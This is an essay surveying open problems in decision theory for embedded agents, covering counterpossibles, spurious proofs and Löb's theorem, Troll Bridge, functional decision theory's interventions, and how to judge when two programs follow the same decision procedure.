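Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs a way to evaluate counterpossibles. People seem able to evaluate some of them. For example, we can imagine how internet security would fail if P = NP, which would mean computers could quickly solve many problems now thought to be intractable. This reasoning would still seem sound even if someone proved that P and NP differ.

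On the standard accounts of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, every counterpossible is true, a view called vacuism. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) gives the example "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured", which is true on this view because squaring the circle is impossible. Vacuism doesn't help the agent, because "If I returned 'five', I would get $5" and "If I returned 'five', I would get $1,000" would both be true.

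Non-vacuists hold that some counterpossibles are false. Daniel Nolan evaluates counterpossibles with impossible worlds, and requires every possible world to be more similar to the actual world than any impossible one. This condition doesn't rank the impossible worlds against each other, and the agent needs that ranking to know whether it gets $5 in the nearest impossible world where it returns "five".

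The problem seems to disappear if the world program takes a strategy as its argument, because we can run `World` on each strategy in turn. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only in set ways. Theories of dualistic agents usually don't model agents that reason about themselves.

One of Slepnev's readers suggested that an embedded agent could use this approach. It would model the world as a function of a variable X that ranges over possible agents, prove what the best of them would do, and then do that. This works with the two notes, and the agent never supposes anything false about its own code. But the agent must already have put X in every place where the world depends on the agent.

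### Looking for proofs

Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* describes a program that compares its options without a theory of counterfactuals. The agent has its own source code and that of `world()`. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if `agent()` returns A, then `world()` returns U". It then returns the A from the proved statement with the largest U. With the two notes, it can prove from the code of `world()` alone that "five" leads to 5 and "ten" leads to 10, so it returns "ten".

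In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Since the agent returns "ten", the statement "if `agent()` returns 'five', then `world()` returns 1,000" is true. Slepnev explains why the agent can't find a proof of it. If it did, it would return "five", because 1,000 is more than 10. `world()` would then return 5, contradicting the proof, so the agent's axioms would be inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent, the statement the agent acts on must be true, because the agent makes its premise true by acting on it.

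A reader wondered why the agent couldn't go through this argument itself, conclude that it won't return "five", and derive the contradiction after all. He then realized that the argument assumes the axioms are consistent, which the agent can't prove.

The argument also applies only to the act the agent performs. As another commenter pointed out, it doesn't establish that the agent would have received $5 if it had returned "five". He showed why this matters if the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose it is 99% confident of these two statements:

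- If `agent()` returns "five", `world()` returns 5.
- If `agent()` returns "ten", `world()` returns 0.

It returns "five" and gets $5. Both statements are true, the second because its premise is false, so the agent has made the worse choice without believing anything untrue.

A valid proof can have the same effect. Benja Fallenstein first noticed the danger, and Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2012), worked out a case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent receives a proof from a separate search program. If the proof is valid and establishes that some act is best, the agent performs that act, and otherwise it works on the problem by its own means. Let X be the statement that the agent gets $5 if it returns "five" and at most $5 if it returns anything else. The search program looks for a proof of X. It might seem bound to fail, since the agent could have $10. But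 suppose that X had a proof:

1. The search program would find the proof and pass it to the agent.
2. The agent would check it, accept that "five" is best, and return "five".
3. The first half of X would then be true because the agent gets $5, and the second half would be true because its premise is false.

So if X is provable, X is true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this conditional. This meets the condition of Löb's theorem, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) states for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Whenever Peano arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X. X therefore has a proof, the search program finds it, and the agent takes $5 over $10.

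Slepnev designed this search program to cause trouble, but he warns that someone could build a similar one by accident. Suppose that `world()` runs a long calculation before it returns 10. The natural proof that "ten" is better is then long too, while the spurious proof can ignore that branch and stay short. A program that first examines acts with short proofs may find the spurious one. If the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the better note for the same bad reason.

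Soares and Fallenstein describe a related procedure that checks outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the acts and returns the first one that provably leads to that outcome. It can fail when it gives advice to a different program. To put their example in dollars, suppose there is also a $1 note, and the agent's entire code is an instruction to take that note. If the procedure considers "five" before "ten", it recommends "five". It can prove that this agent never returns "five", so it can also prove that returning "five" would lead to any outcome, including $10.

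The procedure does better when the agent it advises is itself. If it could prove that it never returns "five", then "five" would provably lead to the best outcome, and it would have to return either "five" or another act that provably leads there. Returning "five" would contradict the proof, so it would return the other act and get the best outcome. If it has no such proof about any of its acts, the implications it finds are genuine. This guarantee requires the procedure to tell whether a proof exists, which no ordinary program can always do. The procedure also doesn't work well in environments that involve chance, where there is often no proof that an act leads to a particular outcome.

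A common remedy for spurious proofs is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves which act it will perform immediately performs a different one. An agent with consistent axioms can then never prove what it will do. But this rule doesn't help with the Troll Bridge problem. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but if the agent crosses and its axioms are inconsistent, a troll destroys the bridge, and the outcome is worth −10. If the agent had a proof that crossing leads to −10, it would cross only if its axioms were inconsistent, and then the troll would destroy the bridge. So if such a proof exists, its conclusion is true, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The agent therefore stays put, although the bridge is safe.

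Demski notes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent can easily pass this test if it takes some notion of physical or logical counterfactuals as basic. It can then accept the proof without concluding that the bridge would collapse if the agent crossed. Functional decision theorists need such a notion anyway.

### Changing the function's output

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains how an ordinary causal intervention works. A causal model has an equation for each variable. To find out what would happen if a variable had some value, one deletes its equation and substitutes that value into the other equations. The old equation is gone, so it can't contradict the new value.

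A causal decision theorist intervenes on her act, whereas functional decision theory intervenes on the output of the agent's decision function. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the procedure. The agent represents the function's output on problem *x* as a variable, FDT(*x*). It sets FDT(*x*) to each possible output in turn, updates every variable that logically depends on FDT(*x*), and calculates the expected utility. In the choice between the two notes, the agent deletes whatever determines the output of `agent()`, then gets $5 when it sets the output to "five" and $10 when it sets it to "ten". It takes the $10 without deriving a contradiction.

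This is easy because only one line of `world()` depends on the agent. Suppose the world also contains a second program that picks a note, and the agent gets a $20 bonus if the two picks differ. The agent's choice then depends on what happens to the second program's pick when the agent considers changing its own.

| The second program | Value of "five" | Value of "ten" |
|---|---|---|
| Always matches the agent | $5 | $10 |
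| Picks "ten" whatever the agent does | $25 | $10 |
| Matches the agent 80% of the time | $9 | $14 |

The second program's code may not show which row applies. Soares and Fallenstein describe two obstacles. The first is drawing a graph that represents the agent's algorithm as a single node, separate from the physical processes that carry it out. The graph must also represent partial matches, like the 80% case, which are harder to find than exact copies. The second is finding a rule for how a change in one algorithm's output affects the others. A program that refers to the agent is clearly affected, but it is unclear how to treat one that correlates with the agent without referring to it, or one that relies on a rough model of it.

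As in causal models, setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway must change nothing else. So if `agent()` returns "ten", setting its output to "ten" must leave the world as it is. But this constraint doesn't determine what happens when the output is set to "five".

It also isn't enough to follow whatever the output entails. In *Action-guiding counterfactuals*, Pruss (2026) imagines that Alice is essentially truthful and essentially omniscient about human affairs, but can influence them only by answering questions. Asked whether there is poverty, she reasons that if she said there was none, there would be none, and since that would be much better, she says so. Pruss calls this absurd. A functional decision theorist could reply that Alice's answer depends on how much poverty there is, not the reverse. Yet in Newcomb's problem the theory lets the contents of the box change with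 the agent's output, as *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes in a defence of causal decision theory. Both verdicts seem reasonable, but they rest on judgement about what depends on what, and nobody has a general rule that produces them.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* treats functional decision theory as causal decision theory with an intervention on the decision rule. The expected utility of a rule d̃ is E[*U* | do(D̃ = d̃)], where D̃ is the variable for the agent's rule. The arrows in the graph represent logical as well as physical causes, and drawing them would require "something like a formal theory of logical causality".

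*Operationalizing FDT*, a recent attempt at such a theory, starts with a difficulty that the two notes don't raise. The agent in Parfit's hitchhiker is supposed to pay because it gets rescued only if its algorithm pays. But when it decides, it can see that it is already in town, which is a result of what its algorithm does. An agent can't already have observed the physical effects of its act, because they lie in the future, but it can have observed the logical effects, so the intervention has to make the agent forget what it observed. Whether the intervention should also cut the links into the decision is a separate question.

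| | Keeps downstream observations | Forgets them |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the links into the decision | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Leaves the links in place | Doesn't pay (evidential decision theory) | Pays |

The post does not settle on either of the two versions that pay. It then tries to define logical causality by conditional independence, the patterns of correlation that statisticians use to infer causal graphs. This requires a probability distribution over mathematical facts from before the agent knew them, so the agent must somehow return to its earlier uncertainty. One alternative is to count two facts as related if a proof of one would help someone write a proof of the other. Even the post's best formulation relies on intuition at one step.

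In functional decision theory, an agent therefore chooses a function's output. This gives the right answer for the two notes with no further theory. With the bonus, the agent can't calculate the value of either note until someone has decided what depends on the function.

### Different output, different code

Jessica Taylor proposed two ways to do without logical counterfactuals. She begins with a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X, although it felt it could have taken Y. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X given the robot's observations. The robot still wants to say it could have taken Y.

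Taylor's first solution is policy-dependent source code. A program computes only one policy, so if the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different policy and therefore different code, and it would not have seen that its code was A. In the case of the notes, the agent reads its code A, which returns "ten". To evaluate "five", it imagines that its code is some other program B that returns "five", and in that world it gets $5. This supposition is consistent, and Slepnev's spurious proof no longer matters, because a proof that A returns "five" doesn't affect a world where the code isn't A.

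Taylor's view gives up an assumption most people make without noticing, that what an agent has seen so far can't depend on what it does later. She holds that the code the robot sees depends on how it will act after seeing it. She thinks updateless decision theory fits naturally with this view, since the supposition is about a whole policy.

Several readers asked which program B is meant. One suggested a copy of A that returns Y in this situation and otherwise behaves like A. Taylor accepted this as one version of her idea, which changes the code as little as possible. She conceded, though, that the alternative code is underdetermined in general. The choice of program doesn't matter in most decision problems, and in some there is a family of programs to choose from, but she agreed that theoretical problems remain.

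The choice of alternative program matters if someone else reads the code. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* uses a program with a constant output as the alternative. This works when the agent is choosing between two banknotes and nobody else reads its code. But in a prisoner's dilemma where the players know each other's code, an opponent may cooperate only if doing so makes the other player cooperate. A constant program doesn't respond to anything, so the agent expects this opponent to defect and defects as well.

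Demski doubted that Taylor had removed the contradiction. If the programmers' work led to A, then a world where the code is B might contradict the facts about how they wrote it. Taylor replied that an agent supposing its code is B should also expect to learn that the programmers wrote B, and so that something in their work was different. The supposition therefore has implications about the past. The difference might trace back to a random event, different initial conditions, different laws of physics, or the agent's being somewhere else in the universe. The supposition changes a great deal about the world, but it doesn't change what a program returns.

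In Demski's next objection, an agent has chosen between the notes many times, and "ten" has always paid $10. To evaluate "five", the agent has to imagine that it is programmed to pick "five" despite this experience. The most probable world where it is programmed that way might be very different from ours. Perhaps this game hardly ever occurs there and "five" is likely to pay $100, in which case the agent would choose "five".

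Demski made the worry more specific with a series of exceptional programs. The Nth takes "five" if there have been at least N rounds and it has taken "five" in at most 1/N of them. If about a tenth of the worlds with such programs pay far more than the real one, the agent will find such a world by around N = 10. It may then never learn to take "ten" more than about 90% of the time. Demski said he was "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent would reason.

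Taylor thought that logical counterfactuals were no better. Suppose an agent that wants money considers taking $5. It could suppose that $5 is the most money it can get, that it wants something else, or that it doesn't maximise anything. She argued that a logical counterfactual commits the agent to the first supposition, which she found the strangest. Demski came to find her approach more plausible, but still expected it to fail on his example. Her reply doesn't seem to answer his worry. A functional decision theorist's supposition may be strange, but `world()` stays the same, so "five" is still worth $5. Taylor would need some other reason why the payoff in a world with different programmers should guide an agent in this one. She expected her view to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory, since both treat what kind of agent you are as a consequence of what you do.

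They also disagreed about what the agent may already know. Demski argued that if the agent ignores the results of its own reasoning when it evaluates policies, there is no reason to trust its beliefs about which code produces which behaviour. If it uses those results, the familiar problems with proofs return. Taylor said that her agent should use what it has worked out by logic but not update on its observations.

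Another reader proposed treating the agent's own code as one more predictor. Learning "my code is A" is then like learning that Omega predicts the agent by running A, and Taylor agreed that the two are similar. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes learning agents with a model of this sort. Such an agent considers a set of possible environments for each candidate policy and values the policy by its expected reward in the worst of them. The set can depend on the policy, as in Newcomb's problem. The agent doesn't need to imagine that A returns something else, because its model already takes the policy as an input. But it does need a good model, and Taylor acknowledged that learning one is a problem for every approach.

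Policy-dependent source code comes closest to making the program something the agent chooses. But the agent still chooses a policy, and its program is whatever would have computed that policy. Taylor later said the idea works less well than she thought when she proposed it.

### No fact about the other output

Taylor's second solution, which she held before the first, is counterfactual nonrealism. On this view, there are facts about what the agent does and observes, but none about what would have happened if it had taken the other note. Before it decides, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so several acts are possible from its point of view. It can work out what follows from taking $5 and from taking $10, then choose the act with the better guaranteed result. Taylor says this is basically how proof-based versions of updateless decision theory work.

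The agent can consider alternatives only while it doesn't know what its code will output. Once it has had time to simulate its own code, it knows that it could only have returned "ten", and every conditional about what happens if it returns "five" is trivially true. An observer with more computing power may know this from the start, so she can't use those conditionals to judge whether the agent chose well. Taylor considered this the main fault of nonrealism. A commenter replied that the observer knows more and is simply more right than the agent. Even so, the observer has no other option to compare with the agent's choice.

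A more practical problem arises when an agent becomes certain of its action too early. If it is sure that it will take the $5, then "if I take the $10, something terrible will happen" is trivially true, and the agent may take the $5 for that reason. Taking the $5 then makes its belief about its action true, as in Slepnev's spurious proof.

Demski suggested that a nonrealist should use conditional probabilities instead of logical implications. The probability of getting $10 given that the agent takes $10 is usually calculated by dividing the probability that it takes $10 and gets $10 by the probability that it takes $10. If the agent knows `world()` and assigns "ten" even a one-in-a-million chance, this correctly gives 1. If it is certain that it will return "five", the formula divides zero by zero. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same problem for versions of updateless decision theory that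 maximise expected utility. Demski proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. He claimed that such an agent could handle both the two notes and Troll Bridge.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) avoids the zero probability by requiring a "grain of uncertainty". Its agents have a single probability distribution over their own actions and observations, and they evaluate an action by conditioning on that action. The grain of uncertainty means that the distribution must give every action a positive probability after every possible history. This guarantees an answer for each note, but the agent can never be certain of what its own code returns, even if the calculation is short enough for it to carry out. The requirement also doesn't ensure that the conditional probabilities are accurate if the agent doesn't know the code of `world()`.

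Demski and Taylor disagreed about whether a nonrealist may think in terms of policies. If the coin in a counterfactual mugging lands heads, the statement "the agent's program returns 'pay' on tails" is still true or false. Demski concluded that anyone who treats an agent as a function from inputs to outputs already believes in facts about what it would have done. Taylor replied that what the program returns on tails is an ordinary fact about a computation. The lamp controller illustrates her point, since `by_sum(0)` equals 1 even in daylight, when the sensor sends 1. Considering an unused entry in a policy doesn't require an impossible supposition, unlike considering a second output for the same input.

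So a nonrealist can describe an agent's policy, but for her the agent chooses only the act it is still uncertain about. In proof search, that act is the output of the agent's own program. By choosing an output, the agent decides which of several conditionals will have a true premise, and anything it can prove about other programs from that premise also holds. It doesn't need a separate rule for what else changes with its output, but it recognises a dependence only if it can find a proof. A functional decision theorist counts dependences the agent can't prove, such as a match that holds only 80% of the time, so she has to explain what makes another system's computation depend on the agent's function.

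## When do two systems follow the same decision procedure?

Functional decision theory is simplest to apply when the other system is an exact copy of the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma against an identical twin, for example, the agent cooperates. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

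Now suppose that the twin is an engineer's translation of the agent's code into another programming language, with all the variables renamed. The agent outputs 1 to cooperate and 0 to defect. The translation does the reverse, and the engineer has wired the machine that records its moves to match. The translation weighs the same considerations as the agent and cooperates whenever she does, so she should presumably treat it as her twin. To justify this, functional decision theory needs a criterion for when two systems follow the same procedure. Levinstein and Soares note that a full specification of the theory will require a non-trivial account of "algorithmic similarity".

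### Same code or same algorithm

Identical source code is the easiest criterion to check, because one only has to compare two texts. It is also too strict, since renaming a single variable breaks it. (Some programs for the prisoner's dilemma do cooperate only with identical code, and so defect against translations of themselves.)

A looser criterion is that both programs express the same algorithm. Most programmers would agree that the translation meets it, but Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise relation between programs captures this idea. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger, while modern textbooks usually divide and keep the remainder. The subtraction version is slower, and a child who hasn't learned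 division could use it, yet most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm. Blass and his co-authors think the answer depends on why someone is asking. A programmer who is short of time or memory may need to distinguish programs that a mathematician would treat as the same.

Even for one person with one purpose, small differences between programs can add up. Blass and colleagues describe a decision tree with 63 yes-or-no questions, though any run needs only six of the answers. One program looks up the answers one at a time as it moves down the tree. Another looks up all 63 in advance and finds the result in an enormous table. Between them is a series of programs, where one looks up the first two answers in advance, the next looks up the first three, and so on. Neighbours in the series differ only in their bookkeeping, but the programs at the two ends look like different algorithms.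 An agent who cooperated only with programs that run her algorithm would have no obvious place in the series to stop cooperating.

In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky places algorithms between programs and functions, and says that whether two programs are essentially the same is "really a subjective decision". *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) starts from the more optimistic hypothesis that a family of relations captures this sameness to some degree. A decision theorist at least has a definite purpose, predicting what the other player will do, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the other player subtracts or divides.

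### Same outputs on every input

Yudkowsky and Soares allow the algorithms to differ. They compare an agent and a predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, but if they work properly, both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say the systems' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function, their term for a logical dependence. This suggests that two systems follow the same procedure if they give the same output on every input.

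By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes the same function as the agent. The theorem applies to every extensional property, meaning one that depends only on the function a program computes, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. Given any program H, we can build a twin of the agent that runs H for *n* steps when it receives an input *n* characters long. If H has finished by then, the twin returns the opposite of the agent's move; otherwise, it returns the same move. The twin therefore computes the agent's function exactly when H runs forever. If we had a general test for sameness, we could use it to determine whether any given program eventually finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

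The criterion is still meaningful despite the theorem, because there is a fact about whether the functions match. An agent can also still recognise particular copies. For example, she could run two lamp controllers on 0 and 1 and compare their outputs. But she may meet twins that she can't classify.

The twin with the extra step shows a second problem with this criterion. If H finishes after a billion steps, the twin differs from the agent only on inputs at least a billion characters long. Nobody will send the twin such an input during the game, so the agent could safely cooperate with it, but the criterion still counts it as following a different procedure. The criterion also counts the engineer's translation as a different procedure, because it gives the opposite output on every input.

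### Agreement on the inputs that matter

Both problems disappear if the systems only have to give the same outputs for the relevant inputs, under some mapping from one system's inputs and outputs to the other's. This idea came up in the comments on Gary Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), a post about Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory. A commenter asked Dai when two computations in the real world should appear in a world program as the same S. He noted that they might run on different hardware and use different algorithms, yet still give the same answers under a suitable mapping. He thought this left so much latitude that a theorist could write the world program in a way that already assumed what depends on the agent's choice.

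The three criteria classify possible opponents as follows:

| Opponent | Same code | Same outputs on every input | Same outputs on relevant inputs, under some mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with a renamed variable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Translation with swapped outputs | No | No | Yes |
| Copy that differs only on an irrelevant input | No | No | Yes |
| Sheet of paper that reads "Defect" | No | No | Yes, if only this game is relevant |

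In Yudkowsky's example from the same discussion, Omega tells the agent that her opponent X will make the same choice as she does, but X is a sheet of paper with "Defect" written on it. If this game is the only relevant input, the paper's output matches that of any agent who defects. If any mapping is allowed, it also matches that of any agent who cooperates, because one could translate "Defect" as "cooperate".

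Yudkowsky says she should defect, because the paper would read the same if she cooperated. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if Omega is reliable, the players almost certainly make the same choice, so she is choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the reason for the match is irrelevant. That is a good argument if she doesn't know what is written on the paper, but if she does, cooperating gets her nothing. The paper counts as following a different decision procedure only if the relevant inputs include other games, such as one with payoffs that would make her cooperate, and someone has to decide which games to include.

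### MacAskill's calculators

MacAskill doubts that physical facts could settle which algorithm a system runs. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator computes each sum and returns its negative, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm in a different notation. MacAskill concludes that which algorithm each calculator runs depends on how we interpret its outputs.

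If he is right, the same applies to an agent and a predictor's simulation of her. Stipulating that the predictor ran a simulation, as he does in the Bomb case, doesn't help, because whether a process simulates her is also a matter of interpretation. Functional decision theory would then recommend taking one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* repeated the calculator example in June 2026.

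A commenter on MacAskill's essay replied that the calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure under different labels. Similarly, an agent may say "two-box" while her simulation says "deux boîtes". The simulation also differs from her in weight, power consumption and speed, but we can ignore these differences because Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on them. In the commenter's view, the problem determines which mapping to use. This works for the engineer's translation, because the recording machine is physically wired to treat 0 as cooperation, and that wiring affects how much money the players get.

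A functional decision theorist could also avoid asking whether the algorithms are the same. Even if the foreign calculator computes the negative of the sum, anyone who sees 7336 on our calculator can infer that the foreign one displays −7336. Both outputs depend on the same sum under either interpretation.

MacAskill expects the same trouble for any account of dependence between different algorithms. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if its states map onto the algorithm's states, and there can be many such mappings. Part of the US economy might match the agent's algorithm under one of them. Then if her algorithm had returned something else, that part of the economy would also have been different, even though it has nothing to do with her choice.

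Demski agreed that this is one of the main obstacles, and that a successful account must avoid this result. He added that he also needs facts about which computations physical systems run for other purposes, such as judging whether an organism is suffering. The problem therefore also arises outside decision theory, but that doesn't make it easier to solve.

A natural remedy is to allow only simple mappings. Reversing a sign is one short rule that works for every sum. A mapping from the economy to an agent's reasoning would probably need a long list pairing each state of the economy with a step in the reasoning, and the list itself would contain the answers that the economy is supposed to compute. However, this remedy leaves open how simple a mapping has to be.

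### Leaving it to the agent's beliefs

Perhaps the agent doesn't need a fact about sameness, only beliefs about what her own output would tell her about the other player's. Suppose that the translation may contain a serious mistake. With probability *r* it is faithful and its move matches hers, and otherwise its move has nothing to do with hers. Cooperating is worth $999,000 more than defecting against a faithful translation and $1,000 less against an unrelated program. She should therefore cooperate if

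*r* × 999,000 > (1 − *r*) × 1,000,

which holds whenever *r* is greater than one in a thousand.

Yudkowsky gave Drescher a definition along these lines: a computation D depends on the agent's computation C if supposing that C has some output lets the agent infer something new about D's output, given the logical facts she already knows. Drescher's post contains a counterexample, a variant of transparent Newcomb with two computations. One correctly predicts whether the agent takes only one box on seeing the million, and the other checks whether some very distant digit of pi is zero. The predictor puts the million in the box if exactly one of them answers yes. Once the agent sees the million, she can infer that the digit is zero if she takes both boxes and isn't zero if she takes one. The digit therefore counts as depending on her choice under the definition, so if she badly wanted it to be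 zero, she would take both boxes.

Yudkowsky suggested that a link should count only if it arises without anyone having already computed the agent's decision. In the counterexample, the agent learns of the link by seeing a full box, and the box is full partly because D computed her decision. Under this rule, then, the digit of pi doesn't depend on her. The rule also excludes the paper, because Omega found the match by working out both choices. It allows the translation if the agent can compare the two programs and see that they match before she knows what either returns. Yudkowsky admitted that his rule looked a bit ad hoc. Drescher doubted that learning mathematics by reasoning differs meaningfully from learning it by observation. Someone who reads a result off the screen of an automatic theorem prover, for example, seems to do both.

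Demski also suggests treating logical counterfactuals as subjective, like the probabilities in a Bayesian's model of a problem. He grants that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. On this approach, two agents who know the same facts about a translation could disagree about whether to cooperate with it without either being mistaken about the translation.

### Partial copies

Being unsure whether a copy is faithful differs from knowing that it is only partly similar. MacAskill gives the example of a predictor who knows only that an agent is Scottish and that Scots tend to take one box. MacAskill thinks a functional decision theorist would take both boxes, because this predictor doesn't run anything like her algorithm. Demski replies that there may be a partial link. If 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale influences how they and the agent choose, then supposing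 that she chose differently might mean supposing that those Scots did too, though that might not be enough to change the forecast.

MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a predictor and a process that merely correlates with the agent. If someone gradually turned one into the other, functional decision theory would at some point switch its recommendation because of a tiny change. A commenter compared this to choosing between two hotels while the price of the more expensive one slowly falls. A small price change can switch which hotel is better, but by then the guest hardly cares which she gets. This answers the objection if dependence comes in degrees, because cooperating and defecting are worth the same at *r* = 1/1000. It doesn't answer the objection if sameness is all or nothing, because the values of the options then jump too.

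*Logical Correlation* proposes two formulas for measuring these degrees. The first compares the outputs of two programs, then works backwards through the contents of their memory, optionally giving less weight to earlier steps. A program that reaches the agent's answer for unrelated reasons should count as less similar to her than one that reaches it in the same way. But differences in output outweigh all the others, so a program that runs the agent's code and reverses every digit of the answer counts as less similar than either. The formula therefore gets the engineer's translation wrong. The second formula compares how much each memory cell contributes to the output, but it still treats two programs as quite different if they compute the halves of an answer in opposite orders.

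One reader of the post suggested that agents coordinate through a third program, identical for both of them, instead of comparing their whole programs. He called this program a contract, and the agents would agree to follow whatever it returns. The translation and the agent would then need to share only the reasoning that decides this game, though they would still have to recognise that they share it.

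Without a good criterion, the two ways of describing an agent face different problems. A theorist who identifies the agent with her source code can require copies to have identical text, but then the agent and a translation of her code both defect and get $1,000 each instead of $1,000,000. Identifying her with a function lets the theorist count the translation as a copy, but only after choosing the relevant inputs and the mapping.

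### A lookup table and a reasoner

A program that reasons about each game and a lookup table with the same answers compute the same function on the games in the table. If the agent knew that her twin matched her on every possible input, she would learn nothing more about its moves by finding out which kind of program it was. But she has usually seen only some of its behaviour. Suppose it made the same move as she did in 1,000 earlier games. If it reasons as she does, it will probably match her in a new game, but if it is a table of those 1,000 games, she can't predict its move in a new game from its record.

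*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that no finite number of behavioural tests can distinguish a lookup table from a program that calculates its answers, but that the program's length can help. A table needs an entry for every tested input and output, whereas a program that calculates its answers stays the same length however many tests it passes. If *N* inputs and their *N* outputs are all different, even an efficient encoding of the table takes about 2*N* × log₂(2*N*) bits. For 1,000 tests, that is about 22,000 bits, so a much shorter program that passes all of them isn't a table of this kind, though it might still compute some other function that happens to agree on the tests. A table of moves in the prisoner's dilemma could be shorter, because it has only two outputs.

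One commenter saw little practical difference between calculating a function and looking up its values in a table, since calculation is just a very good way of compressing the table. The post's author replied that the difference helps predict what a program does on inputs that nobody has tried. Another commenter noted that many programs do some of both. For example, a program might divide its input by ten and look up the answer for the remainder.

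A functional decision theorist also cares where the entries in a table came from. If the engineer filled in the table by running the agent's code on each game, its entry for the present game depends on her function, and she should cooperate with it. If he filled it in at random and it happened to match her function, the table is no different from Yudkowsky's sheet of paper, and she should defect. The two tables could be identical, so the agent might have to know how the table was filled in to tell which one she is facing.

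## Which problems can a decision theory fairly be judged on?

A theory that chooses between policies has to value two programs equally if they compute the same policy. This makes sense only if the rest of the world treats them equally, and it might not. Here is a world that doesn't, in two lines:

```python
def world(source):
    return 0 if source == BY_SUM_TEXT else 1000000
```

`BY_SUM_TEXT` stands for the text of `by_sum`, the lamp controller that calculates its answers. In this world `by_sum` gets nothing, while `by_table` gets $1,000,000 for the same policy, so the policy alone doesn't determine the payoff. Anyone can write such a world for any program by substituting that program's text, and every other program will do better in it, so no program is best in every world.

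Anyone who calls a policy or a theory the best has to say which problems it is judged on. Functional decision theorists use fair problems, in which the payoffs depend only on the agent's behaviour and not on the theory or code that produces it.

### Does Newcomb's predictor punish rational people?

Causal decision theorists were the first to complain of unfairness. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper considered the taunt that two-boxers can't be very smart if they always end up poor. They answered that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

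In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky tests this answer by imagining a predictor that really does hate the followers of some theory Q. At 7 a.m. it checks whether the agent follows Q, and if she does, it leaves box B empty. Her choice doesn't affect this, so everyone, including followers of Q, should take both boxes. Newcomb's predictor is different because it responds only to the choice, however the agent arrives at it.

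The philosopher James Joyce defends the two-boxer through a character, Rachel, who admits she would have been better off as the sort of person who leaves the $1,000. She envies the options such people have, but still thinks taking the money is right for anyone. Yudkowsky replies that the people she envies have only their choice in common. That is true, but Rachel can still say that by the time she chooses, it is too late to become one of them.

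Yudkowsky calls a problem decision-determined if each agent's payoff can be computed by a mechanism that uses nothing about her except what she chooses in the decisions she faces. In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism uses her choice twice, first at 7 a.m., when the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and again at 8 a.m., when she acts. The mechanism may also involve chance, as when the predictor fills the box for a one-boxer only 90% of the time. A problem is action-determined if the mechanism uses only acts she has already performed, which excludes Newcomb's problem.

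He requires a mechanism because a record of past payoffs can mislead. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. The length of illness could still depend on genotype as well as on the choice of vaccine. Perhaps everyone who took B had one genotype, and people with another would have been ill for only a day. The mechanism would then involve genotype, so the problem wouldn't be decision-determined, even though only the choice seems to matter in the record.

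People with the second genotype should still take B if they know all this. So an agent can have a clear best choice in a problem that fails Yudkowsky's test. But we can't compare two patients' decision-making by how long they were ill unless they have the same genotype.

Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem also fails the test. In a footnote, he has the predictor leave box B empty if it foresees that the agent will decide by tossing a coin. Someone who takes only box B because of a coin toss gets nothing, while someone who reasons her way to the same choice gets the million. However, if a policy can assign probabilities to outputs, the coin-tosser and the reasoner have different policies, and the predictor is responding to that difference.

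### From acts to code

Yudkowsky's 2010 definition of a fair problem covers only decisions that the agent actually faces. It excludes counterfactual mugging, because an agent whose coin lands tails is paid for what she would have done on heads. Yudkowsky's later entry, *Updateless decision theories*, gives updateless theories a wider class of fair problems, in which the payoff may depend on the agent's behaviour given any input. For timeless decision theory, his forerunner of functional decision theory, the payoff may depend only on her behaviour given the input she actually received.

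| What the payoff may depend on | Example | Theory suited to the class |
|---|---|---|
| Acts already performed | Eating a berry | Causal decision theory |
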